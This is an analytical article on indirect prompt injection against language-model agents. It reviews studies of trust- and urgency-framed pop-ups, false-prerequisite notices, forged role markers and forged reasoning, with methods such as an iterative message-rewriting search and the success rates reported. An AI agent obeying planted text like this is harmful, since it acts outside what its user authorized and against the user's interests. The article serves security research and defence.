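# Trust and urgency framings as persuasion levers against aligned language-model agents

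## How an agent receives instructions, and how outsiders can add their own

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a user's task by taking actions, such as clicking, sending email and calling other software (its "tools"). If a user asks it to find a dinner recipe and order the ingredients, it searches, compares options, fills a basket and pays. While doing this, it reads web pages, emails and screens partly written by strangers, some of whom may want it to do something else. Security researchers call text planted to redirect an agent "indirect prompt injection".

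Trust framing and urgency framing are two ways of wording such text. Trust framing makes it look like a message from a high-status source, such as the platform or a security system. Urgency framing makes it look like something to deal with first, mainly through a false prerequisite, which is a false claim that the user's task cannot continue until the agent takes some step. Fraudsters have long used both on people. Developers put the models underlying agents through alignment training, which comes after pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse harm. Some researchers suspect that this training also makes a model easier to persuade with text that imitates an instruction from a higher authority. Here, an "aligned agent" is one whose model has had alignment training, whether or not the training succeeded.

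### One turn of the loop

An agent works in turns. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of an action at turn $t$ as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t).$$

Here $f$ is the model and $p$ is the user's request. The trajectory $Tr_{t-1}$ records every action so far and the resulting observations. The memory $M_t$ persists between tasks and holds the system prompt (the standing instructions of the developer or operator), the user's preferences and summaries of earlier conversations. The model uses all of these to produce an action $a_t$, either a tool call or a message to the user. The action changes something in the outside world, and an observation comes back, such as a list of recipes, the body of an email or a screenshot. The software adds the action and observation to the trajectory, and the next turn begins.

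For agents that operate a screen, *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter form that omits the history: $(R, A) = \pi(I, S)$. The agent takes an instruction $I$ and a screenshot $S$, and produces a written reasoning trace $R$ and an action $A$, such as a click at given coordinates. Researchers read the trace for clues to why the agent clicked where it did.

The user's request usually enters the model's context once, while observations accumulate as the agent works. After twenty turns, most of that context can easily be text that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

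The system prompt, the user's turns and tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words or, for screenshots, encoded pieces of image. Developers mark where each part begins and ends with special tokens called role markers. These markers are the only sign in the format of who is speaking, and they don't enforce any separation between the parts. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with how databases work (David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). A database engine can keep commands and data apart, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such internal separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers do train models to rank the system prompt above the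 user and the user above tool output, which is called the instruction hierarchy, but this ranking is a learned tendency. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection, the database version of the problem, can be.

The markers are also coarse, because a single pair encloses a whole tool result however many people wrote it. A screenshot of an inbox, for example, contains the mail service's buttons, subject lines from forty senders, and perhaps an advertisement. The model largely has to guess the provenance of each part, meaning where it really came from, based on how it looks and reads, and whoever wrote the text can influence that guess.

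How the software prepares a page affects that guess too. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to summarise 100 web pages on which they had found real planted instructions. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they saw only the page's plain text, 1.1% when they saw the HTML code and 0.2% when they saw the server's full raw response. Many of the instructions were in parts of the page that a human visitor never sees. The HTML contained signs of this, but in plain text the hidden instructions looked like ordinary paragraphs. Part of the drop, however, occurred because raw responses are long, and about a quarter of those runs ended in an error before the model produced anything usable.

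### Instructions from outsiders

Indirect prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, meant to make it do something its user did not ask for. It is called indirect because the attacker never interacts with the system, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker is the person typing to the model. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements, where a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it.

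Whether an instruction in a document counts as an indirect prompt injection depends at least as much on the user's request as on the instruction's wording. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) imagine a document that includes an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, that sentence is part of what the agent should summarise. If the user told the agent to work through the document's steps, sending the report is what the user wanted. A filter that examines only the sentence cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the user has authorised the agent to do. Siu and colleagues' definition accounts for this by requiring both that the agent follows instructions from a source without the authority to give them and that the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

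The second condition causes most of the problems. Mail services do sometimes ask people to sign in again, and an agent that refused to act on anything it read on a screen would be safe but not very useful.

Outsiders can give instructions to screen-operating agents through environmental injection, which *MobileProbe* (2026) defines as the form of indirect prompt injection in which the attacker places instructions in the visual environment that the agent perceives. On the web, an attacker may be able to hide text in a page's code. Android isolates apps from one another, which largely prevents an outsider without special privileges from doing this, so the attacker has to use content that the app displays anyway, such as a listing or a message. Lu and colleagues study pop-up windows. In their model, the attacker replaces the screenshot $S$ with $S' = \mathrm{Overlay}(S, p)$, where the pop-up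 $p$ has a visual appearance (position, size, colour) and a message. The experiments that identified trust and urgency as persuasion levers kept the appearance fixed and rewrote the message.

### What the attacker controls

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, is narrow. The attacker controls some text that the agent will read, but not the model, the system prompt or the user's request, and usually does not know what the request is. Siu and colleagues use a wider model that includes malicious users and attackers who corrupt an agent's memory to affect later sessions. Those threats are real, but trust and urgency framings matter most when the attacker can only supply text in an observation.

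Not knowing the user's request limits an attacker less than one might expect. In the set-up of Lu and colleagues, the attacker can't see the user's instruction or the agent's reasoning during the attack, but can rehearse beforehand on test agents whose reasoning is visible. The attacker can also infer a good deal from the application, such as that a user with a shopping site open is probably shopping.

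Researchers also differ in how much of the screen they assume an attacker controls. Lu and colleagues drew their pop-ups over local copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube. Someone who can only send email cannot draw a window over the mail service's interface, but can write a subject line that resembles a notice. The pop-up results therefore apply to an outsider with more control over the screen than an email sender has.

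Trust and urgency framings both make sense given that outsiders cannot write in the system prompt or change the user's request. Outsiders can still imitate the style of a system prompt or claim that the user's request depends on something else.

### A notice in the mailbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the oldest unread email. The agent opens the mailbox and takes a screenshot. The page has a notice across the top, in what looks like the mail service's own style, saying that the mailbox needs attention before older messages will load. The notice has a button to proceed and a small cross to close it. The claim is false, since all the messages are there and the agent could reach them by scrolling down. In this harmless version, the button only records the click. The notice combines a trust framing (it seems to come from the mail service) with an urgency framing (the agent seems unable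 to reach the email without dealing with it first).

The agent may act on the pop-up notice and click its button. It may dismiss the notice, either by closing it or by remarking in its reasoning that the notice is suspicious or irrelevant, and continue the search. Or it may ignore the notice and keep scrolling through the mail. Lu and colleagues call the second outcome active rejection and the third passive neglect. They count a click inside the target button as a success for the attacker and a click on the close button as a rejection. For all other trials, a second language model reads the agent's reasoning trace and judges whether the agent identified the notice and set it aside or never engaged with it. The distinction between rejection and neglect is less certain than the distinction between either of them and success, because it can depend on a model's interpretation of the agent's reasoning.

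| Outcome | What the agent does | Counts as a successful attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on it | Clicks the notice's button | Yes |
| Dismisses it (active rejection) | Closes the notice or sets it aside in its reasoning, then searches | No |
| Ignores it (passive neglect) | Searches without engaging with the notice | No |

The user gets the same result whether an agent rejects a planted instruction or neglects it, but the two cases support different predictions about its later behavior. An agent that closed the notice had at least registered it, whereas one that scrolled past may have missed it and might well obey a version it did see. Registering an instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist it, since in six of their runs Khodayari and colleagues saw a model point out the planted instruction and then follow it.

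The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent takes the action the attacker wanted:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{trials in which the agent takes the target action}}{\text{all trials}}.$$

If an agent sees the mailbox notice 200 times, clicks the button 30 times, closes the notice 50 times and scrolls past it 120 times, the rate is 15%. The rate would also be 15% if the agent closed the notice in the other 170 trials, so it helps to count the three outcomes separately. Two rates are comparable only if the tasks, the target action and the number of attempts per trial are alike. A click in a single turn is much easier to get than a completed bank transfer. The rate also doesn't measure what happened to the user's own task. Chang and colleagues separate attacks meant to disrupt that task from attacks meant to preserve it. The second kind is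 harder to spot, because an agent that clicks the button and then finds the oldest unread email still returns the right answer, which gives the user no reason to look further.

### Planted text on live websites

Website owners and criminals already plant text for agents, most of it cruder than the mailbox notice. The 2026 trade-press reports are based on research by security companies. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* relays a March report by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which describes twelve live cases. Mascellino (2026) relays a Zscaler report of the same title, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, on two campaigns. One used a false prerequisite, with fake software documentation that presented a $3 licence key as the fix for an error, and 4 of 26 models paid for it in Zscaler's sandbox. The other passed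 off a counterfeit cryptocurrency site as the authoritative one. Two of the 26 models accepted it in some set-up, but none did when they had the genuine site for comparison. One website appears in both the Unit 42 and Zscaler reports, and neither report traces a real payment to a deceived agent. Google scanned a public archive of the web and found mainly pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep agents away, though its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42's figures are a poor guide to how often such text claims authority or urgency. It labels 85.2% of the persuasion and evasion methods it saw "social engineering", but it gives that label even to a bare order to print one word five million times. Khodayari and colleagues offer a better count, mostly from an October 2025 crawl. Of 15,387 planted instructions, 2,864 (18.6%) used authority or urgency,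 usually to reinforce a plain order to drop the current task, and these came from only 127 of 2,042 hosts. Their search started from stock phrases, many of them orders to drop the current task, so it would probably have missed a page that carried only a plausible false notice.

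## The pop-up experiments that identified trust and urgency

Lu and colleagues first posted their pop-up experiments in May 2025 and published a revised version in July 2026. They began by asking whether a deceptive pop-up works on an agent because of its appearance or its wording. If appearance is the cause, developers could concentrate on helping agents see the screen properly, but if wording is, an agent can read the pop-up correctly and still follow its instructions. They hypothesized that appearance determines whether the agent perceives the pop-up, while wording determines whether it complies. Once the text is legible, further changes in appearance should then make little difference.

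### Appearance against wording

In a pilot, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model from Alibaba, and GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, on 100 tasks drawn at random from their full set. Every pop-up carried the same message, but the researchers tried 18 combinations of size (three, from 300 by 150 pixels to 720 by 300), horizontal position (left, middle or right) and highlighted text colour (black or red). Depending on the combination, Qwen2.5-VL clicked the attacker's button in 13.3% to 19.4% of trials and GPT-4V in 28.3% to 40.0%. Red text, which might seem more urgent, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's rate from 19.4% to 14.4% when the pop-up was in the middle of the screen.

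Chance could account for most or all of this variation. At a true rate of 16%, an estimate from a hundred trials has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so the lowest and highest of 18 estimates could easily differ by six points even if appearance had no effect. The same is true of GPT-4V's twelve-point spread.

Rewriting the message had a much larger effect. The click rate rose from 16.2% of trials with the starting text to 68.4% with Lu and colleagues' final wording for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4V.

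The comparison between wording and appearance is imperfect because the figures for wording come from the main test on all 252 tasks, while those for appearance come from the pilot. GPT-4V's starting rate in the main test, 23.6%, is lower than any rate it had in the pilot. Measured from the most successful pop-up in the pilot, the gain from better wording is about 21 points for GPT-4V instead of 38, though it is still 49 points for Qwen2.5-VL. Lu and colleagues also chose the 18 designs in advance but improved the messages through a search that used feedback from the agents. A comparable search over appearance might have found something more effective than red text.

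The designs were also all opaque, legible boxes with a close button. *SusBench* (2025), a test of how agents cope with manipulative web design, includes pop-up advertisements that vary more. Those that people and screenshot-only agents failed to avoid were mostly designed to be hard to dismiss, for example with a close button that was difficult to see. So the pilot supports the claim that wording matters more than size, position and colour in a readable box, but it doesn't show that appearance is unimportant in general.

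An earlier study had suggested that a pop-up's wording matters. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested pop-ups on agents built on five leading models of the time, in desktop and web tasks. The agents clicked a pop-up on 86% of the steps where one appeared. When the researchers left the box blank, the rate fell to between 0% and 3.7%. Halving the pop-up's size reduced the attack's success by no more than six points. The researchers expected the attack to remain about as effective as long as the text was readable, which is close to the hypothesis that Lu and colleagues later tested.

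Zhang, Yu and Yang's results also suggest that an alarm unrelated to the user's task works less reliably than a message that seems to be about that task. Their standard pop-up opened with a short summary of the user's actual request, which a real attacker would seldom know. When they replaced the summary with a fake virus alert, the success rate barely changed for a desktop agent that worked from screenshots alone (93.3% to 90.0%). It fell from 91.8% to 58.3% for a desktop agent that also received a text description of the screen, and from 62.1% to 1.1% for a web agent of the same type. The researchers suspected that safety training on text helped these agents resist the alert when it also appeared in the text description. The desktop and web agents ran on different models, however, so the much steeper fall on the web could come from the model as well as the setting.

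### From five kinds of persuasion to two

Lu and colleagues chose trust and urgency after an exploratory count of the messages that had succeeded against three agents. They classified these messages by five dimensions of persuasion: authority, general persuasion, urgency, social proof (the suggestion that other people are doing it) and threat. They grouped authority and general persuasion as "trust-aligned". Of all the successes, 56.6% were trust-aligned, 40.0% were urgency-aligned, and the remaining 3.4% used social proof or threats. The pattern was similar for each agent, with the trust-aligned share between 51.1% and 59.0%. The researchers therefore dropped social proof and threat and built their search around trust and urgency.

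These percentages are shares of successes, not success rates. If 57 of every 100 messages tried had been trust-aligned, a share of 56.6% would mean these messages worked no better than average. Comparing the five kinds of persuasion would require knowing how often each was tried. The merged category is also very broad, since "persuasion" could cover almost any convincing message that isn't plainly a threat or a deadline. The count was a reasonable way to decide where to search first, but it doesn't show that social proof and threats are weak.

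The trust strategy is the trust framing already described, with technical language added. Lu and colleagues think it exploits alignment-trained agents' tendency to defer to system-level instructions. The urgency strategy relies on a false prerequisite, so it differs somewhat from urgency in the everyday sense. The message may include a deadline, but its essential claim is that the task is blocked.

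The choice of strategy depends on how the agent failed to comply. If the agent closes the false mailbox notice, the researchers assume that it recognised interference, and a language model rewrites the text to seem more official and trustworthy. If the agent scrolls past, they assume that the notice did not seem important enough, and the rewrite stresses the claim that the search for the oldest unread email is blocked. The agent then sees the new version, and the process repeats until the agent clicks the button or five rounds have passed.

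The evolutionary search repeatedly rewrote a single message, whereas many such searches maintain a population of variants. Following one message required fewer queries and made it easier to see which change had preceded a success. Another model then compared the successful sequences and derived general rules from them. Each rule links a type of site, such as email or shopping, with trust or urgency and a general pattern for the message.

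The main test used these rules without further search. A model identified the site, looked up the relevant rules and wrote a message without access to the user's request or the agent's reasoning. The success rates therefore measure how often messages worked without being adjusted to the particular agent's response.

### The main test

The full set contained 252 tasks, divided equally among local copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube. Lu and colleagues adapted the Amazon tasks from WebArena, a collection of web tasks for agents, then converted them into similar tasks for the other sites. For example, adding an item to a basket became starring an email. They tested GPT-4V, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, and two models designed to operate screens, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS.

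They compared their refined messages with the unrefined starting text, messages that a language model wrote based on the screen without any rules, and the version of the 2024 pop-up attack that uses a guess about what the user wants. The table shows the average success rate across the four sites.

| Agent | Starting text | Model without rules | 2024 attack, guessing the user's aim | Refined messages |
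|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16.2% | 38.8% | 26.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 20.4% | 54.5% | 58.9% | 84.7% |
| GUI-Owl | 4.1% | 34.0% | 45.3% | 59.3% |
| UI-TARS | 25.6% | 41.9% | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4V | 23.6% | 44.4% | 44.0% | 61.4% |

The refined messages had the highest average success rate against every agent, ranging from 59% to 85%. Their highest rate on a single site was 96.3%, against Qwen3-VL on Amazon. Qwen3-VL was much easier to redirect than Qwen2.5-VL under all three of the stronger attacks, so the newer version was not safer here.

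Much of the improvement over the starting text did not require the rules. Pop-ups that a model wrote after looking at the screen, without the rules, succeeded in 34% to 55% of trials, and the rules added another 17 to 30 points. That gain is hard to attribute to trust or urgency, because the pop-ups written without the rules may also have used official language or false prerequisites. The test shows that the method produces effective pop-ups, but the starting text was not a neutral version of the same instruction, and the test does not measure how much either framing adds to a plain request to click.

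Lu and colleagues report that their method led consistently across the sites, but two results for individual agents contradict this. On YouTube, GUI-Owl clicked on 56.5% of the pop-ups from the 2024 attack and 48.7% of the refined ones. The gap was larger on Gmail, where the refined messages worked on GPT-4V in only 18.5% of trials, compared with 26.4% for the starting text, 29.1% for the messages written without rules and 49.7% for the 2024 attack.

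GPT-4V on Gmail had been one of the easiest targets during the search, when it took an average of only 1.07 rewrites to produce a success. The attack worked less well after the researchers turned those successes into rules. One possible reason is that the rules for Gmail also had to reflect what had worked on other agents. Another is that the model writing the final messages could no longer see the user's task or the agent's reasons for refusing.

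The search was fast for the other agents too, averaging between 1.18 and 1.71 rewrites per success. Lu and colleagues infer that effective messages form a "dense semantic attack space", meaning that a working message has many close variants that also work. As further evidence, they converted the successful messages into embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and found that these lay close to a smooth surface when projected into three dimensions. They suggest that a defence might detect whether an input falls in this attack space.

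The speed of the search suggests that an attacker doesn't need rare or carefully tuned wording, although the search had the advantage of access to the agent's reasoning after each refusal. The embeddings add little evidence. The messages came from one set of rules, so they would be expected to resemble each other. The plot also contains only successful messages, so it would look just as smooth if failed messages lay in the same region.

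### What the trust and urgency counts record

Lu and colleagues counted trust and urgency separately for each agent in the search, including Qwen2-VL, an older Alibaba model that was not in the main test.

| Agent | Trust | Urgency | Trust as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 126 | 3 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 126 | 13 | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL | 106 | 17 | 86% |
| GPT-4V | 94 | 33 | 74% |
| GUI-Owl | 37 | 117 | 24% |
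| Qwen2-VL | 36 | 142 | 20% |

From this, Lu and colleagues conclude that most models are mainly susceptible to trust, and name GUI-Owl as the opposite case. They don't mention Qwen2-VL in their discussion, although urgency makes up an even larger share of its total than of GUI-Owl's. Two of the six agents therefore don't fit the pattern.

The larger problem is that the counts don't show which framing is stronger. The search used a trust rewrite when an agent had dismissed a pop-up and an urgency rewrite when it had ignored one. An agent that dismisses nearly everything will therefore accumulate trust rewrites, whether or not urgency would have worked just as well. UI-TARS's total of 126 to 3 mostly reflects that it dismissed pop-ups instead of ignoring them. To compare the framings, the researchers would have had to try both on the same agents after the same kind of refusal.

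It is also not certain what the numbers measure. The paper's table presents them as successes, but in every row they add up exactly to the total number of rewrites. GPT-4V, for instance, has 94 for trust and 33 for urgency, which equals its total of 127 rewrites. At its average of 1.18 rewrites per success, 127 rewrites would correspond to only about 108 successes. The columns most likely count every rewrite of each kind, including those that failed. If so, they reflect even more directly how the agents refused.

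This would explain why urgency accounts for 80% of the total for Qwen2-VL but 9% for Qwen2.5-VL, a later generation of the same model family. The older model may have tended to overlook pop-ups, while the newer one tended to notice and dismiss them. This is a simpler explanation than one upgrade turning a model that responds to blocked tasks into one that responds to official notices, which seems unlikely. It is still uncertain, because a language model may often have judged whether a pop-up was dismissed or neglected.

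The sites differ less than the paper's discussion suggests. Lu and colleagues describe YouTube as more open to urgency and Gmail as more open to trust. But urgency makes up about 41% of the combined counts for all six agents on each of YouTube, Amazon and Discord, and only Gmail differs, at 31%.

The categories overlap. Threats were part of the marginal 3.4% in the exploratory count, but in the rules that came out of the search, threats of losing a session, a basket or account access are a standard way to create urgency. The researchers also direct that trust rewrites seem relevant and necessary to the user's task, which is close to their definition of urgency. In their summary of the rules, they attribute 79.5% of successful cases to trust and urgency in combination. The two are hard to separate in a message like the mailbox notice, where each claim makes the other more believable. The experiments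 support the view that an apparently official notice about a blocked task is effective, but they provide much less support for ranking trust against urgency.

### Static pages, single clicks and older models

The copies of the four sites were static, and each trial consisted of a single decision. The agent therefore could not scroll or reload the page, as it could on a live site, and perhaps discover that nothing was blocked. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* that most studies of such attacks are not realistic enough.

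But longer tasks can also help the attacker by providing more opportunities. In one of the 2024 experiments, an agent clicked the pop-up in only 10.4% of the steps where one appeared, but did so at least once in 44% of the tasks. The danger may also continue after the first click. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL ran for several steps with no defence and completed the attacker's final goal in 89% to 92% of runs.

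A click is also imperfect evidence that the message persuaded the agent. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary disruptions with no attacker behind them and saw UI-TARS click on pop-ups unnecessarily, even when nothing covered the button it needed. UI-TARS also had the highest success rate of the five agents with the unrefined text in Lu and colleagues' main test, and some of those clicks may reflect general clumsiness with pop-ups. This matters less when comparing two messages shown to the same agent, since the clumsiness should affect both.

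Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four web applications, so their rules may not carry over to others, such as banking or healthcare portals. They also note that their search sorts every refusal into one of two types, so it may miss more complex messages that would work on highly capable models.

The most obvious limit of these experiments now is the models they tested. Zhang, Yu and Yang left GPT-4V out of their study in 2024 because OpenAI had already deprecated it, and the other agents that Lu and colleagues tested use small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested later models on complete shopping tasks. It kept a pop-up in the same place and changed its message from a discount offer to a system update or an error that needed fixing. When given only a brief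 warning that websites might be untrustworthy, OpenAI's GPT-4o clicked in 62% of cases for the update and 53% for each of the other two. The study had 45 tasks, so the system update's apparent advantage amounts to about four tasks. OpenAI's later GPT-5.1 did not click on any of the three.

GPT-5.1 was unusually resistant for its generation. Given the same brief warning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on the discount pop-up in 62% of cases. When Shi and colleagues had a language model tailor the message to the user's goal, Claude clicked every time and GPT-5.1 in only 2% of cases.

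## Why text can pass for a system message

Lu and colleagues suspected that official-looking pop-ups work because alignment training teaches models to defer to system-level instructions. For this to be true, models must give some sources more weight than others and mistake planted text for one of the favoured sources. Developers do train models to rank sources, and experiments show that models often misjudge the source of a text. There is weaker evidence that they mistake planted text for the system prompt in particular.

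### How models learn to rank sources

The best-known training method comes from OpenAI. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models of the time gave every instruction full privileges, like a computer that runs every program with administrator rights. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply the instruction hierarchy instead.

The training data depended on whether a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks for answers in Spanish, the model should comply. To teach this, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions they did the opposite, and trained the model to answer as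 if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Let $c$ be the legitimate context, $x$ the conflicting instruction and $y^*$ a good answer to $c$ alone. The supervised part of this training then amounts to minimising

$$-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid c, x),$$

so that adding $x$ leaves the answer unchanged. Where the model could not simply ignore the instruction, the target was a refusal.

For web browsing, Wallace and colleagues trained one model to write instructions that would confuse another. They inserted these instructions into search results and used the answer to the original results as the target. To simplify, they assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool output was a conflicting one.

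The trained model was up to 63% more robust than the baseline on the main tests and up to 34% more robust on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. It also more often refused harmless requests written to resemble attacks. Two of the paper's examples are user messages disguised as official system announcements. Only the baseline obeyed them, so the training taught resistance to at least some crude trust framings.

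Ordinary training data may strengthen the ranking further. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that chat logs and records of agents at work nearly always show a model obeying its system prompt, so a model that learns from them comes to trust text labelled as a system prompt, even without special training. It concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement, because any text with a privileged label gains that label's influence.

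OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to follow a "chain of command" with five levels of authority: root (rules that nobody can override), system (OpenAI's own system messages), developer, user, and guideline (defaults that give way to context). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level training method and notes that earlier published methods stopped at three or four.

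Web pages, retrieved files and tool results have no authority of their own in this scheme. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which summarises documents from several AI companies, draws from the *Model Spec* the rule that, by default, text from a lower-ranked channel, however authoritative it sounds, cannot override a higher-ranked instruction. The 2024 version of the *Model Spec*, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already told models to treat instructions inside tool outputs as information.

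Trust framing would achieve nothing if models followed this rule perfectly, but OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These tests also cover things like personality and tone, so the scores don't measure how well the models follow the chain of command.

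### Who the model takes to be speaking

The ranking applies to roles, so it protects an agent only if the model can tell which role each passage belongs to. Role markers are supposed to indicate this. In training, however, the style of a passage nearly always matches its markers, so text between user markers also sounds like a user. A model can therefore do well in training by relying on style, and this becomes apparent only when style and markers disagree, as when a web page contains a command written in a user's voice.

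*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether role markers determine which role a model assigns to text. The researchers put the same passages of ordinary web text between the markers of five different roles. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activations which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers next put text written by real users between tool markers. In four open models, the probe gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role no more than 20%. If the markers had determined the role, the probe would have classified the text as tool output.

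Text in the style of a model's private reasoning gave a similar result. In one conversation the probe rated it 85% likely to be reasoning when it had the correct markers, 83% when it had none, and 85% when the markers attributed it to the user.

The more a model confuses injected text with user text, the more often it obeys that text. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 ways of presenting the same command, to send a secret file to an outside server, and planted them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the model's activations looked least like those for user text to 70% where they looked most like them. Presentations that explicitly said the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% ranked by this similarity.

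The presentations also differed in other ways, such as formatting, and some of those differences could have affected both the probe and the agent's behavior. A different attack, which added forged reasoning to harmful requests in a chat, gives stronger evidence that style is a cause. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so a model apparently doesn't need a good argument to act on text that it treats as its own conclusions. Forged reasoning also worked on agents. Most of the models tested obeyed an ordinary planted command in 0% to 2% of trials, but every model obeyed in 56% to 70% of trials when forged reasoning was attached.

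In a shorter experiment, Ye and colleagues found that system text behaved differently from text that passes for the user or for the model itself. How strongly a model represented a passage as system text depended mainly on its position. The signal was weaker further along in the context, and adding system markers to later text made no difference. An agent usually reads a planted notice late, after the real system prompt, the user's request and perhaps many earlier screens. If the finding holds generally, the model would hardly represent the notice as part of its system prompt, however good the imitation. The notice could still succeed by sounding like a request from the user or by looking like a normal part of the website.

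### Three meanings of authority

When researchers write that an attack uses "authority", they can mean quite different things. The false notice in the mailbox could claim authority in three ways:

- It could imitate the format of a trusted source, by copying the mail service's design or, in plain text, the role markers that the agent's software uses.
- It could claim rank or expertise in an ordinary sentence, for example by giving the head of IT security as its author.
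- It could claim that someone has already approved the step, for example that the user agreed to these checks when opening the account, or that company policy requires them.

Damianakis and Psounis make a similar division in their classification of prompt injections, which separates a text's apparent source, the reason it gives to comply, and the situation it describes. They also found that attacks usually combine several techniques, which makes it hard to attribute an attack's success to any one of them.

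The three claims would also matter to different degrees if they were true. A real notice from the mail service would still be tool output, which has no authority over the agent. The real head of IT security may have no authority over a private user's mailbox. Real approval from the user would be enough, because it would bring the step within what the user has delegated to the agent. A false claim of approval therefore misrepresents the fact a careful agent should care about most, which is whether the user authorized the step.

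### Forged role markers

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested the most literal imitation of format by putting copies of a model's role markers inside a tool result, so that the planted text appeared to be a system message followed by a user's request. The tests used two standard collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Across six models with public chat formats, adding the markers to the same plain-text instruction raised the average attack success rate from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, never followed the plain version on InjecAgent but followed the marked version in 57.3% of cases.

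The effect of the markers varied a good deal. On InjecAgent, xAI's Grok-2 barely changed (16.5% to 17.7%). Chang, Jun and Lee suggest that its format separates roles only lightly, so copying it conveys little authority. Their AgentDojo results fit this explanation less well, because Grok-2 gained 13 points there, not far behind the 20 points gained by GLM-4.5, whose markers are much more explicit.

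Markers borrowed from another model's format also worked, and they worked better the more they resembled the target's own. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that a model responds to how closely the style of a text resembles that of a role. The experiment doesn't show which forged role mattered, because the text imitated both a system message and a user message. Models only weakly represent late text as system text, so the forged user message may well have caused most of the effect.

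A pop-up in a screenshot reaches the model as an image, so an attacker cannot use it to insert forged system-message markers as text and has to rely on official language and appearance.

### Rank, expertise and majority opinion

A planted message can also claim to come from someone important without imitating the format of a system message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such claims with the formal separation between system and user. The researchers added pairs of incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five, to 100 writing tasks. Six models satisfied a single requirement in 75% to 91% of cases. When one requirement was in the system message and the other in the user's message, the models obeyed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. Adding a sentence that the model must always follow the system's requirement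 raised this to at most 63.8%.

For three of the models, the researchers then put both requirements in the user's message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. If $R_1$ is the share of responses that satisfied only the higher-ranked requirement and $R_2$ the share that satisfied only the lower-ranked one, their score is

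$$\text{priority adherence} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}.$$

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue scored higher than the system/user separation. Geng and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to social hierarchies, which they learn from ordinary text, than to the roles developers add later.

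Each requirement came from the higher-ranked person half the time, so a model that ignored rank would score about 50%. Compared with that baseline, the CEO's rank hardly affected Qwen, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO. Of the three cues, only majority opinion moved all three models in the expected direction.

The system message's scores for Qwen and Claude are far below 50%, so these models preferred the user's requirement rather than treating the two equally. This may be because the user's requirement came last and alongside the task, and giving a user the length of text they asked for is hardly misbehavior. The results show that system messages often fail to override an ordinary user's wishes and that a claimed majority is persuasive. They provide much less support for the idea that rank or expertise is a powerful lever.

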